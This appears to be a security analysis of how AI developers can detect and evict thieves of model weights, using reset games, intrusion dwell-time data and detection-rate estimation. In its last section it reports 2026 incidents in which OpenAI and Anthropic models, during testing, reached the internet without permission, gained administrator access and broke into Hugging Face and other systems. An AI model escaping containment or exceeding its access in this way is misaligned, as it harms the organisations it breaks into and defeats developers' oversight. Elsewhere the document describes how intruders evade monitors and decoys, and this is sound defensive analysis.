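The result depends on the attacker not knowing when the resets happen. An attacker who learns the defender's timetable can strike just after each reset and keep control almost permanently. To drive the attacker out, the defender then has to reset more often than every k₁ days (1.5 days in the example), and the defender's benefit falls back to 1/3.

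Resetting at random times can help the defender. The table shows the defender's benefit against an attacker who learns the time of the last reset whenever it attacks. In the middle column, the time since the last reset doesn't help predict the next one. In the last column, the defender waits a fixed period after each reset before the random wait begins.

| Cost of an attack relative to a reset | Fully random timing | Fixed wait, then random |
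|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

An intruder with an open connection to a server learns of a reset when the connection drops, without having to attack again. If it can get back in immediately, random timing doesn't help the defender, who again needs an average interval between resets shorter than k₁.

That interval could be very short if the attacker is a state. If an attack costs $10 million and access to the developer's network is worth $1 million a day to the state, k₁ is 10 days. If access is worth $10 million a day, k₁ is one day, and the developer would have to rebuild everything daily.

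The defender can improve its position by making resets easier or attacks harder. In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues recommend virtual machines, which run as software on a shared physical computer. Restoring one from a clean copy takes a couple of minutes, whereas a physical machine needs a full wipe and reinstallation. They also suggest splitting a secret across several servers, so an attacker must break into all of them.

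A cheap reset may also be weak. It won't remove an intruder who has altered the clean copy or taken over the physical computer underneath. If the developer doesn't find and close the original security hole, the intruder may be able to return for much less than the first attack cost.

### Why monitoring still helps

Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that any information about the attacker's moves helps the defender, who can then reset when it is most useful. The drop-out result therefore doesn't show that a defender with cheap resets can do without detectors.

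Suppose an intruder gets in about once every 100 days, whatever the defender does, and stays until the next reset. The defender loses one day's worth of control with each reset. Without detectors, the best interval between resets is about 14 days, and the defender loses about 14% of the value of full control to intrusions and resets together. Now suppose a detector catches half of the intruders after two days on average, and each alarm triggers an extra reset. The best interval for scheduled resets rises to 20 days, and the total loss falls to about 11%. The defender still needs scheduled resets because the intruders the detector misses would otherwise stay indefinitely.

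In the game, a player who presses the button learns who was in control. A developer that resets its systems learns this only if it examines the old machines, so it should copy their disks and logs before wiping them. Finding an intruder this way would also help the developer estimate how many others its detectors miss.

### A reset doesn't bring back the weights

Van Dijk and colleagues say their model of a whole system suits an attacker who wants lasting control, "as opposed to achieving a one-time mission". Stealing weights is closer to a one-time mission. Rebuilding a server restores the developer's control of it, but the thief keeps whatever it has copied.

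This makes the equilibrium worse for the developer. Although the defender in the example controls the servers two-thirds of the time, a thief who needs 15 hours to copy the weights would have enough time on 79% of visits, and needs only one successful visit. After that, even resetting every hour would not reduce the harm from that model.

Resecuring can still protect whatever the thief hasn't copied yet, including the rest of a file that takes months to copy and the developer's next model.

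*FlipLeakage* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2016) comes closer to this situation. In this game, the attacker takes a random amount of time to compromise the system fully, and information leaks steadily while it tries. A reset can't undo those leaks, and it may leave the attacker with anywhere from none to all of its former control. The attacker sees each reset and starts again immediately.

In one of their examples, the attacker needs an average of 3.3 units of time for a full compromise. If one unit is a month, the results are:

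| Cost of a reset, in days of full control | Best interval between resets |
|---|---|
| 6 | 26 days |
| 12 | 44 days |
| 21 | None: resetting isn't worth the cost |

The defender should reset less often when resets are more expensive, and give up if they are too expensive. It should reset more often when the attacker is faster, but give up if the attacker is so fast that the defender would lose control too soon after each reset.

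Even this model assumes that a completed theft can be repeated. The attacker collects a prize each time it fully compromises the system, and the defender regains part of what it lost at each reset. But a second copy of the weights would be worth almost nothing to a thief, and the developer can't make stolen weights secret again. The model also lets the attacker benefit from leaked information immediately, whereas half a set of weights may be useless until the attacker has the rest.

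### Interrupting a slow copy

The idea that leaked information stays leaked is still useful for slow thefts. Suppose a theft needs 200 days of access, like the one in the previous section where the developer checks its model's responses, and the developer resecures everything every 30 days. The thief can keep the pieces it has already copied, so it needs only about seven entries. If it had to start again each time, it would never finish.

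How much this delays the thief depends on how quickly they can get back in. The next table, also an illustration, compares a thief who returns immediately with one who needs 10 days to get in each time.

| Interval between resets | Entries needed, immediate return | Entries needed, 10 days to get in | Total time, 10 days to get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resets | 1 | 1 | 210 days |
| 60 days | 4 | 4 | 240 days |
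| 30 days | 7 | 10 | 300 days |
| 15 days | 14 | 40 | 600 days |
| 10 days | 20 | Never finishes | Never finishes |

A thief who returns immediately after each reset still finishes in about 200 days, however often the developer resets. For the slower thief, resets greatly delay the theft once the interval between them gets close to the time the thief needs to get back in. Under the earlier assumption that a stolen model loses half its value every six months, a theft that takes 300 days yields 32% of the original value, and one that takes 600 days yields 10%.

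The extra entries also cost the thief money. Seven entries at $10 million each cost $70 million, which might deter a criminal group. But a state that values the weights at $10 billion would break even only at 1,000 entries, so the developer would have to reset about every five hours to make the theft unprofitable.

Each new entry also gives the developer another chance to notice the thief. If each one has an independent 10% chance of setting off an alarm, seven entries have a 52% chance of setting off at least one. The chance is lower if the thief uses the same undiscovered flaw every time. The thief could avoid some of the extra entries by copying faster, but that would make the outgoing data easier to notice.

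None of this helps much against a fast theft. If the weights were compressed 16-fold, the same theft would take 12.5 days, well under the month between resets.

### Several servers at once

A developer keeps its weights on many machines, so it also has to decide whether to reset the machines together or separately. In *FlipThem*, Laszka, Horvath and colleagues extend the game to several resources. They consider both an attacker who must control all the resources at the same time and an attacker who needs only one.

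The best policy differs in each case. Suppose there are three resources, and both players act on each one at random times and at the same average rate. If the attacker needs all three and always attacks them together, it holds all three 50% of the time against a defender who resets them together, but 25% of the time against one who resets them separately. Separate resets work better because regaining any one resource is enough to lock the attacker out.

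If the attacker needs only one of the three resources and attacks them separately, it holds at least one 87.5% of the time when the defender resets them separately, and 75% of the time when the defender resets all three together. Separate resets are less effective because an attacker who loses one resource may still hold another.

Servers that each hold a full set of weights fit the second case, so the developer should reset them together. Operators usually restart a few machines at a time to keep a service running, but an intruder could then move from a machine that hasn't been reset to one that has. A developer with enough spare capacity could instead start a clean set of servers on a separate network, move its customers to them, and shut down all the old ones.

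Large models often run across several machines, each holding part of the weights. A thief needs every part but doesn't need to control all the machines at once, so the first case doesn't apply. The thief can copy one part in January and another in March, and resetting the first machine in February doesn't take back the first part. Splitting an encryption key across servers has the same weakness unless each reset also makes the old pieces useless.

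Laszka and colleagues also found that the defender's benefit can jump as it resets more often, because at some point the attacker gives up. A small cut to a developer's resetting budget could therefore bring the attacker back, possibly without the developer noticing.

### Insiders

Resets assume that the attacker has to break in. An employee with legitimate access gets new credentials after each reset like everyone else.

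*BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) adds an insider to the game. The insider may be stealing for personal gain, taking money from the attacker, or leaking information by accident, for example by falling for a phishing email. The defender doesn't know which, only how likely each is. In every case the insider takes or leaks a share γ of what the defender controls.

If attacks are expensive enough relative to resets, an active insider lowers the defender's equilibrium benefit from 1 − k₀/k₁ to 1 − γ − k₀/k₁. In the earlier example, an insider who leaks 20% would reduce it from 0.33 to 0.13, and one who leaks one-third or more would reduce it to zero. The defender's best reset rate stays the same as long as the benefit is positive, because resetting more often doesn't stop the insider.

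The model fits an insider who steadily leaks research secrets better than one who copies the weights. An employee who can read all the weights needs to copy them only once, so the leaked share is effectively 100%.

### What the defender would need to know

In *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, Collins, Xu and Brown (2024) reviewed 80 papers that apply game theory to computer security. They call FlipIt's assumption that attackers don't know which machines they control "largely flawed", and its assumption that defenders know nothing about the state of their systems "unrealistic". Defenders often have some information from detectors and logs, even if it is unreliable.

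The criticism is hard to dispute for the attacker, since an intruder can usually tell whether its access still works. It less clearly applies to the defender in weight theft. If a state evades a developer's detectors 90% of the time, the developer learns little from quiet logs about whether the state is inside, so the assumption of a blind defender is roughly right, though it fits much less well when the attacker is a criminal gang.

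Collins and colleagues raise another problem that may matter more in practice. Economists often use an equilibrium to predict where players will end up after adjusting to each other, but a security team has to calculate its strategy in advance, which requires knowing the attacker's abilities and aims. In FlipIt, the team needs k₁, which depends on the attacker's cost per attack and the value it places on a day of control. A developer facing a foreign intelligence agency would have to guess both.

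A defender that misjudges the attacker's costs can lose control for long periods without noticing. Suppose the defender in the example thinks an attack costs three days' worth of control, so it resets every six days and expects the attacker to give up. If an attack really costs 1.5 days, the attacker's best response is to attack about every four days. The attacker will be in control 65% of the time, while the defender believes no one is attacking.

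The exact intervals from these games are therefore poor guides to how often a developer should rebuild its servers. The games show more dependably that resets should be more frequent when they are cheaper, and that the interval between them has to be short compared with the time an intruder needs.

### When to resecure without an alarm

A developer can also schedule rebuilds without modelling the attacker's strategy, using the response threshold from earlier. In one example, a $10 million rebuild averted $290 million of expected harm if an intruder was inside, so it was worth doing once the chance of an intruder passed 3.4%. Suppose each month brings a 1% chance of a new intruder, and a rebuild removes anyone inside. The chance of an intruder starts at zero after a rebuild and then climbs even if there are no alarms, to a level that depends on the detectors.

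| Monthly chance of noticing an intruder who is inside | When the next rebuild is worthwhile, if there is no alarm |
|---|---|
| 0% | Month 4 |
| 10% | Month 5 |
| 20% | Month 6 |
| 30% | Never |

As in the polio example, the probability settles at *r*/*s* if the silence continues, where *r* is the monthly chance of a new intruder and *s* is the monthly chance of noticing one. The developer should therefore resecure on a schedule if

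r/s > K/A,

where *K* is the cost of a rebuild and *A* is the harm it averts if there is an intruder. Otherwise it should wait for an alarm. With these numbers, the dividing line is a 29% monthly chance of noticing an intruder. Below that, better detectors only lengthen the interval by a month or two until they get close to the line.

The developer should use the value of *s* for the intruder it worries about most. For example, if detectors notice 60% of criminals each month but only 2% of state intruders, the developer should respond to criminals when an alarm sounds and use scheduled rebuilds against states, provided that a rebuild would remove a state intruder. If a rebuild works only half the time, *A* is halved, and the chance that an intruder is present must be twice as high to justify the cost.

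Monthly rebuilds can't protect a model that a thief can copy in 15 hours, but a well-timed rebuild can still protect the next model. The best time is just before the new weights first reach the servers, when an intruder waiting for them has not yet copied anything. A rebuild the following week might evict the same intruder only after it has copied the whole file.

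## What attacker dwell times show about detection

Dwell time is how long an intruder is inside a victim's systems before being noticed. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a widely used source, reports a median of 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. Mandiant, which Google owns, investigates break-ins for the victims, and its figures come from more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025.

That is already too slow to stop many intruders. Mandiant's red teams, who attack clients with permission to test their defences, need only five to seven days on average to achieve their objectives, according to Google Cloud.

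Espionage takes much longer to discover. The median dwell time in 2025 was 122 days, both for espionage cases and for North Korean IT workers, who use false identities to get hired as remote staff. That is about ten times the 12.5 days a thief needed to copy compressed weights in an earlier example.

These figures leave out every intrusion that nobody noticed and every one whose victim did not hire Mandiant. They probably exclude many quick discoveries, because a company that catches an intruder within an hour may not need outside help. SecurityWeek wrote of an earlier edition that the figures "do not provide globally complete or accurate statistics".

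### Who notices the intruder

Victims often learn of an intrusion from someone else. The table shows who first alerted them in Mandiant's 2025 cases.

| Source of the first warning | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or systems | 52% | 41% |
| An outside organisation | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

Of the intrusions that came to light, victims discovered 43% themselves in 2024 and 52% in 2025. These figures exclude intrusions that were never discovered, so they aren't detection rates. If victims learned of only 60 of every 100 intrusions, then at the 2025 share they would have found about 31 themselves.

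In the other 48% of cases, someone else told the victim first. A developer can't count on being told if a state steals its weights and keeps the copy to itself, although an allied intelligence agency might still discover the theft by monitoring the attacker.

*Faster attacks and 'recovery denial' ransomware reshape threat landscape* (CSO Online, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 25 days when an outsider warned the victim and nine days when the victim found the intrusion itself. The gap was similar a year earlier, when *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gave 26 days for warnings from outsiders, ten for internal discovery and five for warnings from attackers.

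The intrusions that outsiders reported are ones the victims' own detectors had missed until then, so they are probably harder to detect on average. The 16-day difference is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much sooner better internal monitoring would find an intrusion.

### Intrusions that nobody finds

Suppose intruders break into 100 companies. Sixty find out, with a median dwell time of 14 days, and the other 40 never do. The published median is 14 days because it leaves out the 40 undiscovered break-ins, which have no discovery date.

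The next table varies the number of intrusions that are eventually discovered. It assumes that, for those intrusions, the chance of discovery is the same every day.

| Intrusions found, out of 100 | Published median | Time until half of all 100 are found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 days | 14 days |
| 80 | 14 days | 20 days |
| 60 | 14 days | 36 days |
| 40 | 14 days | Never |
| 20 | 14 days | Never |

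Statisticians call this problem truncation, meaning that cases beyond some limit are missing from the sample and their number is unknown. By contrast, when a medical trial ends with some patients still alive, the researchers don't know how long those patients will live, but they know how many there are and can allow for them.

Truncation shortens published dwell times even if every victim eventually finds out. Suppose a new espionage group breaks into one company a day throughout 2025, and each victim takes up to two years to notice, with every delay equally likely. The true median is one year. But by the end of 2025 only a quarter of the victims would know, and the median among them would be about 107 days. The 2025 figures could not include a dwell time of more than a year for this group, because it had not been active for that long.

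### Why a rise or fall is hard to interpret

The global median dwell time was 146 days in 2015, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). It has fallen since, though Bisson (2018) reported a rise from 99 days to 101. The median was down to 16 days by 2022 and reached a low of 10 in 2023, before rising to 11 and then 14.

The median dwell time can rise when detection improves and fall when it worsens, so this trend may not be a long improvement followed by a small setback. The table starts from the example above, in which victims find 60 of 100 intrusions, and changes one thing at a time.

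| Change | Intrusions found | Published median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 14 days |
| A new tool uncovers 20 old intrusions | 80 | 22 days |
| The same 60 intrusions take twice as long to find | 60 | 28 days |
| Victims find the same 60 in half the time | 60 | 7 days |
| Victims stop finding the 20 that used to take longest | 40 | 8 days |

A security team that found a third more intruders might see its median dwell time rise from 14 days to 22 and think its detectors were getting worse. If 20 more intruders went unnoticed and the median fell to 8 days, the team might take the drop as good news.

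Dwell times also depend on the mix of attackers. Ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they demand payment to unlock a victim's files, while spies try to stay hidden. In a press release carried by Medianet (2024), Mandiant called the fall in dwell time from 16 days to 10 in 2023 a "significant improvement in global cybersecurity posture". It also said the likely cause was an increase in ransomware, from 18% of incidents to 23%. If so, much of the fall came from criminals announcing themselves, which doesn't help defenders detect spies.

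The mix of attacks then shifted back toward espionage. Ransomware made up 13% of investigations in 2025, according to CSO Online. Espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups Mandiant observed, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%.

A change in the mix of criminals and spies can easily move the median this much. Suppose the median dwell time is nine days for criminals and 122 for spies, with a constant daily chance of discovery for each. The overall median is about 10 days if spies make up 10% of the sample and about 15 days if they make up 30%, although neither kind of intruder has become harder to catch.

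Mandiant has offered two explanations for the 2025 rise. Its report cites the number of espionage and North Korean cases. In *M-Trends 2026*, the company's blog post on the report, Kutscher (2026) says the rise likely reflects attackers' growing skill at evading defences. Victims may also have become better at finding old intrusions, as the increase in internal discovery suggests. All three explanations could be true at once, and the median isn't enough to tell them apart.

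### BRICKSTORM and the missing logs

The longest dwell times in the 2026 report come from intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that lets an intruder return to a network unnoticed. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Another BRICKSTORM*, attribute these intrusions to hackers with suspected links to China. The victims included American technology companies and law firms, and the intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days. (This is a mean, which a few very long cases can pull up, so it isn't directly comparable with the medians.)

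The intruders installed the backdoor on equipment that can't run ordinary security software, such as network appliances and the systems that manage virtual machines. They used real employees' passwords to move around the network. In at least two cases they cloned servers that held credentials and read the files from the clones without switching them on, so the security software on them never ran.

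An AI developer has particular reason to worry about these intruders, because in several cases they logged in to a company's internal code store and downloaded whole repositories. At one company they prepared for eviction by installing a new copy of the backdoor after the investigation had begun, set to stay inactive until a date months later. Kutscher adds that the backdoor routinely survives reboots and standard clean-up, so a developer that resecures its servers but not its network appliances may leave the intruder in place.

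Many companies delete their logs after 90 days to save on storage. If an intruder has been inside for 393 days, the records of the first 303 are gone. Investigators may see what the intruder did last month, but not how it got in or what it took last year. If the intruder copied the weights in its first month, the company would have deleted the evidence about nine months before anyone looked for it.

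Logs can expire before a break-in is discovered in ordinary espionage cases as well. The median dwell time in Mandiant's espionage cases was 122 days, so 90-day logs would not have covered the initial entry in at least half of them. Yoder and colleagues often couldn't establish how the BRICKSTORM intruders got in because the logs had expired. In several cases the intruders had also removed the backdoor, and investigators found it only in old backups.

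If a developer discovers an intruder but is missing logs, it may not be able to find and close the original security hole, and it can't rule out that the weights were stolen. Mandiant warns that companies in this position may have to assume the worst case and disclose it.

Expired logs can make measured dwell times too short, because investigators date an intrusion from the earliest trace they can find, and the first traces may be gone.

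### SolarWinds: one odd alert

In late November 2020, an alert at the US security company FireEye showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. FireEye later told Congress that such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out. The company investigated anyway, and over 100 of its staff worked on the case for several weeks.

They traced the intrusion to Orion, a network management program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. Russia's foreign intelligence service had hidden a backdoor in Orion's software updates, according to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021) by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, and the Russians chose a smaller number of them to spy on.

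The SolarWinds attackers broke into nine federal agencies and 100 companies, The Washington Times (2021) reported. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, said that no one had detected the intrusion before FireEye did, despite the government's multibillion-dollar cyber defences. FireEye had missed it for several months. The attackers were active in its network for only a few hours at a time, sometimes with a week in between, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for 'several months' in FireEye's network*.

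In early January 2021, Warner said the intrusion would still be undetected if FireEye had not come forward, The Record reported. Nobody can test that, but the discovery depended on someone following up a kind of alert that usually has an innocent cause. Because FireEye investigated, about a hundred victims could learn of long intrusions at almost the same time. Otherwise, the intrusions at the agencies and other companies might never have appeared in any dwell-time statistics.

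The estimated length of the SolarWinds intrusion also changed. In April 2021, GAO put the start in September 2019, about 15 months before the public disclosure. By the time GAO published *Cybersecurity* (2022), the company's chief executive had moved the start back to as early as January 2019, which lengthened the estimated dwell time by about half, to about 23 months.

The 2022 report also found that agencies had preserved different amounts of data, which limited the evidence that investigators could collect. Six months after the discovery, the government was still working to remove the intruders, and House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022) warned that attackers "may still have as-yet-undiscovered access to federal networks".

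### Volt Typhoon: five years or more

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, broke into American communications, energy, transport and water companies. US agencies and industry partners first disclosed its activity in May 2023, and the agencies then learned how far it extended while responding to incidents at the victims. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), published jointly with the NSA, the FBI and other agencies, reports signs that the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years.

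The group rarely used malware once it was inside. It logged in with stolen passwords, used administration tools already on the machines and deleted selected log entries. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours, when a login would look suspicious. Because passwords change, it came back for new ones, and at one victim it probably copied the password database from three different servers over four years.

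The Volt Typhoon intruders otherwise did very little, and the agencies concluded that they were preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis rather than gathering intelligence. Someone stealing model weights has to send out a very large file, which creates a chance of detection that Volt Typhoon mostly avoided. The case is therefore better evidence of how long a state could wait inside a developer's network for the next model than of how long it could go unnoticed while copying one.

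A thief who only wants the current model could copy the weights in a day and leave, and the developer would then have to discover the theft from whatever traces remained.

### What a developer can take from the figures

The BRICKSTORM intruders went unnoticed for more than a year on average, and Volt Typhoon went unnoticed for at least five years at some of its victims. Other capable intruders may have stayed even longer and still not have been found.

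The bound helps developers decide how long to keep logs. Mandiant recommends keeping administrative logs from network devices for at least a year, but the average BRICKSTORM intrusion would outlast a one-year log by four weeks. If only a few machines can read a developer's weights, keeping those machines' access logs for five years or more should cost little compared with the losses the developer risks by not knowing whether a thief took the model. The logs should be on a separate system, where an intruder on those machines can't delete them.

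Dwell times don't provide the detection rate *d* that a developer needs to interpret silence from its detectors. If a developer with a 20% prior and no false alarms used Mandiant's 52% internal discovery figure for *d*, it would conclude that silence lowers the chance of theft to 11%. If its detectors would really catch only 10% of state thefts, the correct figure is 18%. Mandiant's median dwell time of 122 days for espionage doesn't help the developer choose between these rates, because the median would be the same however many other spies the victims had missed.

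## Estimating how many intrusions go unseen

A developer's detection rate *d* is the number of intrusions it noticed divided by the number that took place. Its incident log contains only the first number, and more careful record-keeping wouldn't supply the second, because a developer can't log intrusions it hasn't noticed. If the log lists 15 intrusions, the true total could be 15, 30 or 300, which would make *d* 100%, 50% or 5%.

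To estimate *d*, the developer needs to know about some intrusions independently of its own detectors. The simplest way is to stage the intrusions itself.

### SILENTSHIELD

In 2023 a red team from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, broke into a large civilian federal agency without warning its defenders. The exercise, called SILENTSHIELD and described in a 2024 CISA advisory, lasted about eight months. The team spent the first five imitating a hostile state's hackers and the last three helping the defenders improve their detection.

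The team got in through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months, and separately through a phishing email. It took full control of the agency's Windows network and from there reached other federal organisations. It then switched to a wider and often cruder set of methods, hoping the defenders would notice. After five months the team told the agency's security centre about the intrusion, which the centre didn't appear to be investigating.

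A bug in one of the team's tools once caused 8 GB of continuous traffic in an afternoon, and the agency's monitoring didn't flag it. At that rate, a thief could move a 1 TB model, compressed 16-fold, in eight afternoons.

CISA says the team went undetected throughout this phase, but the target agency's software and some of its staff had picked up signs of the intrusion. Security software quarantined several of the team's tools, including the file from the first phishing email, but staff didn't always read the alerts as part of their daily routine. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange network activity without the security centre knowing. The red team watched them investigate and reinstalled its tools elsewhere.

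So *d* has to measure how well the whole organisation detects intrusions. If software raises an alert for 90% of intrusions, staff read half of those alerts, and they recognise an intrusion in 60% of the alerts they read, *d* is 27%. Better software could raise *d* to 30% at most, while reading every alert would double it to 54%.

The exercise was easier for the defenders than a real attack in one respect, because the team left all the system logs in place, but an AI developer probably patches its servers faster than this agency did. Iannacone and Bridges (2019) note in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* that red-team tests generally produce a list of weaknesses rather than a measurement. SILENTSHIELD is an example. Its single missed intrusion is statistically compatible with any detection rate up to 95%, but the unread alerts are a specific problem that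 another organisation can check for.

### How much a run of successes proves

A developer could repeat such exercises and count the misses. Suppose it stages 30 intrusions and notices all of them. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this happening is (1 − m)^30, which is about 4% for a miss rate of 10%. Statisticians usually rule out any miss rate that would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. This excludes miss rates above 9.5%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about one intrusion in ten.

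With no misses in *n* exercises, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. Even a few misses raise it considerably.

| Exercises | Missed | Highest miss rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 45% |
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 30 | 3 | 24% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

Thirty exercises as long as SILENTSHIELD's first phase would take more than 12 years if the developer ran them one after another, and its network would change completely in that time. Shorter drills are more practical. For example, a trusted employee could copy a dummy file the size of the weights off the servers, using a different route each time because 30 drills by the same route would be closer to one trial than to 30. But these drills test only the last step of a theft, and running them often may teach analysts to assume that a real alarm is another drill.

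The limits in the table also apply only to attackers like the testers. The defenders in SILENTSHIELD were used to catching their own organisation's red teams, which relied on particular methods. According to CISA, a new team using different methods evaded nearly all of their detections. Even an accurate record of 30 catches against the in-house team would have made the defenders too confident that they could catch other attackers.

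Detection software has the same weakness. Iannacone and Bridges describe a widely used test dataset from 1999 on which programs did badly on two types of attack, because the test attacks differed too much from the training examples. The same methods did far better when other researchers mixed the training and test data.

A developer that wants to know how well it would detect a state's intrusion therefore needs testers with a state's skills and, if possible, methods its defenders have never seen. Few such testers work outside government. A team that uses zero-days in an exercise risks exposing them, so even a friendly intelligence agency may keep its best methods out of the test.

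### Tests of security products

A developer could instead look for its security software's detection rate in public tests. The best known are the ATT&CK Evaluations, run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. In the 2025 round, MITRE's testers imitated Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group, and Scattered Spider, a criminal group. The testers divide each attack into small actions called sub-steps and classify how each product responds to them.

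Sophos, one of the vendors, reports that its product raised useful alerts for 100% of the sub-steps. SecurityWeek reports that several others advertised 100% scores in particular categories. It also quotes a Forrester analyst who warned the year before that such claims shouldn't be trusted.

Even a 100% score, reported honestly, wouldn't measure the share of real intrusions a developer would detect. MITRE says vendors work with its own experts on the evaluations, and it doesn't rank the products. The attacks imitate groups whose methods are already known. The test also can't include the customer's staff, who may have many alerts to read. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* notes that some products, including Sophos's, generated hundreds of alerts, though many were of medium or low priority.

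The evaluations are more useful for comparing whether products detect attacks in time. Forrester describes separate protection tests, which check whether a product stopped an attack before the intruder could steal credentials or gain a lasting foothold. A developer could use these results to choose software, then stage intrusions to find out whether its own staff respond to the alerts.

### Comparing two lists of intrusions

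Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch is marked. The method, called capture-recapture, also works on intrusions if two sources find them independently.

Suppose a developer's own sensors find 30 intrusions, outsiders find 20, and 12 are on both lists. The sensors found 12 of the outsiders' 20, or 60%. If they also find 60% of all intrusions, then 30 is 60% of the total, which must be 50. In general, the estimated total is

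N = n₁n₂/m,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the overlap. The lists contain 38 different intrusions (30 + 20 − 12), which leaves 12 that nobody has seen.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard 95% interval for the total extends to about 61, so the number of unseen intrusions could be anywhere from zero to 23.

The larger problem is that an intrusion neither source can detect doesn't affect any of the three counts. In every row of the next table, the sensors find 30 intrusions, the outsiders find 20 and the overlap is 12.

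| Intrusions that neither source can see | True total | Estimated total | True detection rate of the sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 60% |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 30% |
| 250 | 300 | 50 | 10% |

The estimate is also too low if some intrusions are merely harder for both sources to find. Imagine 50 noisy intrusions and 100 quiet ones. The sensors find 80% of the noisy ones and outsiders find 40%, but each finds only 10% of the quiet ones. On average, the sensors find 50, outsiders find 30, and 17 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 88 intrusions, with 25 unseen, when there were really 150, with 87 unseen.

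State intruders are likely to be hard for anyone to detect, so capture-recapture will usually undercount them. The estimate can also be too high if the developer evicts intruders as soon as its sensors find them, because outsiders may never get the chance to find the same ones, which makes the overlap small. Mandiant's figures on who first alerted the victim can't be used in this formula because they don't show whether the other source would also have found the intrusion.

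A single AI developer may have too few serious intrusions to use the method. If its sensors have found two intrusions and outsiders have found a third, the lists don't overlap, so the formula gives no estimate. A government agency could pool lists from many companies, but the estimate would describe the average company, not any particular developer.

### Decoys and warnings from outsiders

A developer can also plant decoys that no employee has a reason to use, such as files that look like model weights or accounts with tempting names. Almost any use of a decoy is suspicious, so false alarms are rare, though a backup program or a curious employee may cause one.

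Decoys help catch intruders and measure how well other detectors work. Suppose ten intruders touch a decoy over several years, and the ordinary sensors had already detected four. The sensors' detection rate for intruders who touch decoys is then about 40%, although with only ten cases it could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

This calculation leaves out intruders who recognise decoys. A thief who opens one file at random from a directory containing the real weights and four convincing decoys has an 80% chance of setting off an alarm. A thief who first watches which file the servers load will avoid all four decoys. In SILENTSHIELD, the red team read the agency's monitoring rules from machines it had taken over and learned where it could safely put its tools. A state could look for a list of decoys in the same way, so the developer should keep that list off the protected network.

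Warnings from outsiders give the developer another sample of intrusions. If outsiders report ten intrusions and the developer already knew about only three of them, its detectors are probably missing most intrusions of the kind that outsiders see. This comparison is useful for estimating intrusions by criminals who sell what they steal, but much less useful for estimating those by a state that keeps its copy private.

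### How long developers took to notice their own models

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real-world systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents offer some evidence about detection because both companies had detailed records of what the models did.

The best-documented case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* says that OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for several days before the company realised. The detailed timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published later, shows that the answer depends on when one starts counting:

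| Event | Date | Days until the alert on 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| A model first reaches the internet without permission | 26 May | 54 |
| Models gain administrator access to an internal software server | 26 June | 23 |
| Models break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 8 |

The estimate also depends on what counts as noticing. An OpenAI team saw some of the unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in July didn't understand its significance. That incident began because the models' activity had crashed the software server, much as performance problems exposed the intruder at the British water company. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing, and by 8 July the models were back on the internet. Axios reported that they then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

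OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which wasn't running during these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI tested the system on an incident it had already studied closely, so the result probably overstates how well the system would do against something new. A human thief also wouldn't leave a written account of each step for the system to monitor.

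Anthropic took longer to notice its incidents and found them only by searching. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 old test runs. Within a day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, the earliest dating from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The evidence had been in its files for up to about three months. The review's first count was incomplete, since the company reported a fourth incident in September (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026; CBS News, *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, 2026).

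These delays don't measure how quickly OpenAI or Anthropic would notice a thief near its weights. Anthropic ran its tests on separate machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems, and neither company monitored the tests live with the systems it used elsewhere. Developers presumably watch their weights more closely. But in both cases a company had evidence of an intrusion for weeks without acting on it, and the same could happen with evidence in the access logs for weights. The intruders were much easier to study than a state would be, since the developers could read their reasoning and every command they ran.

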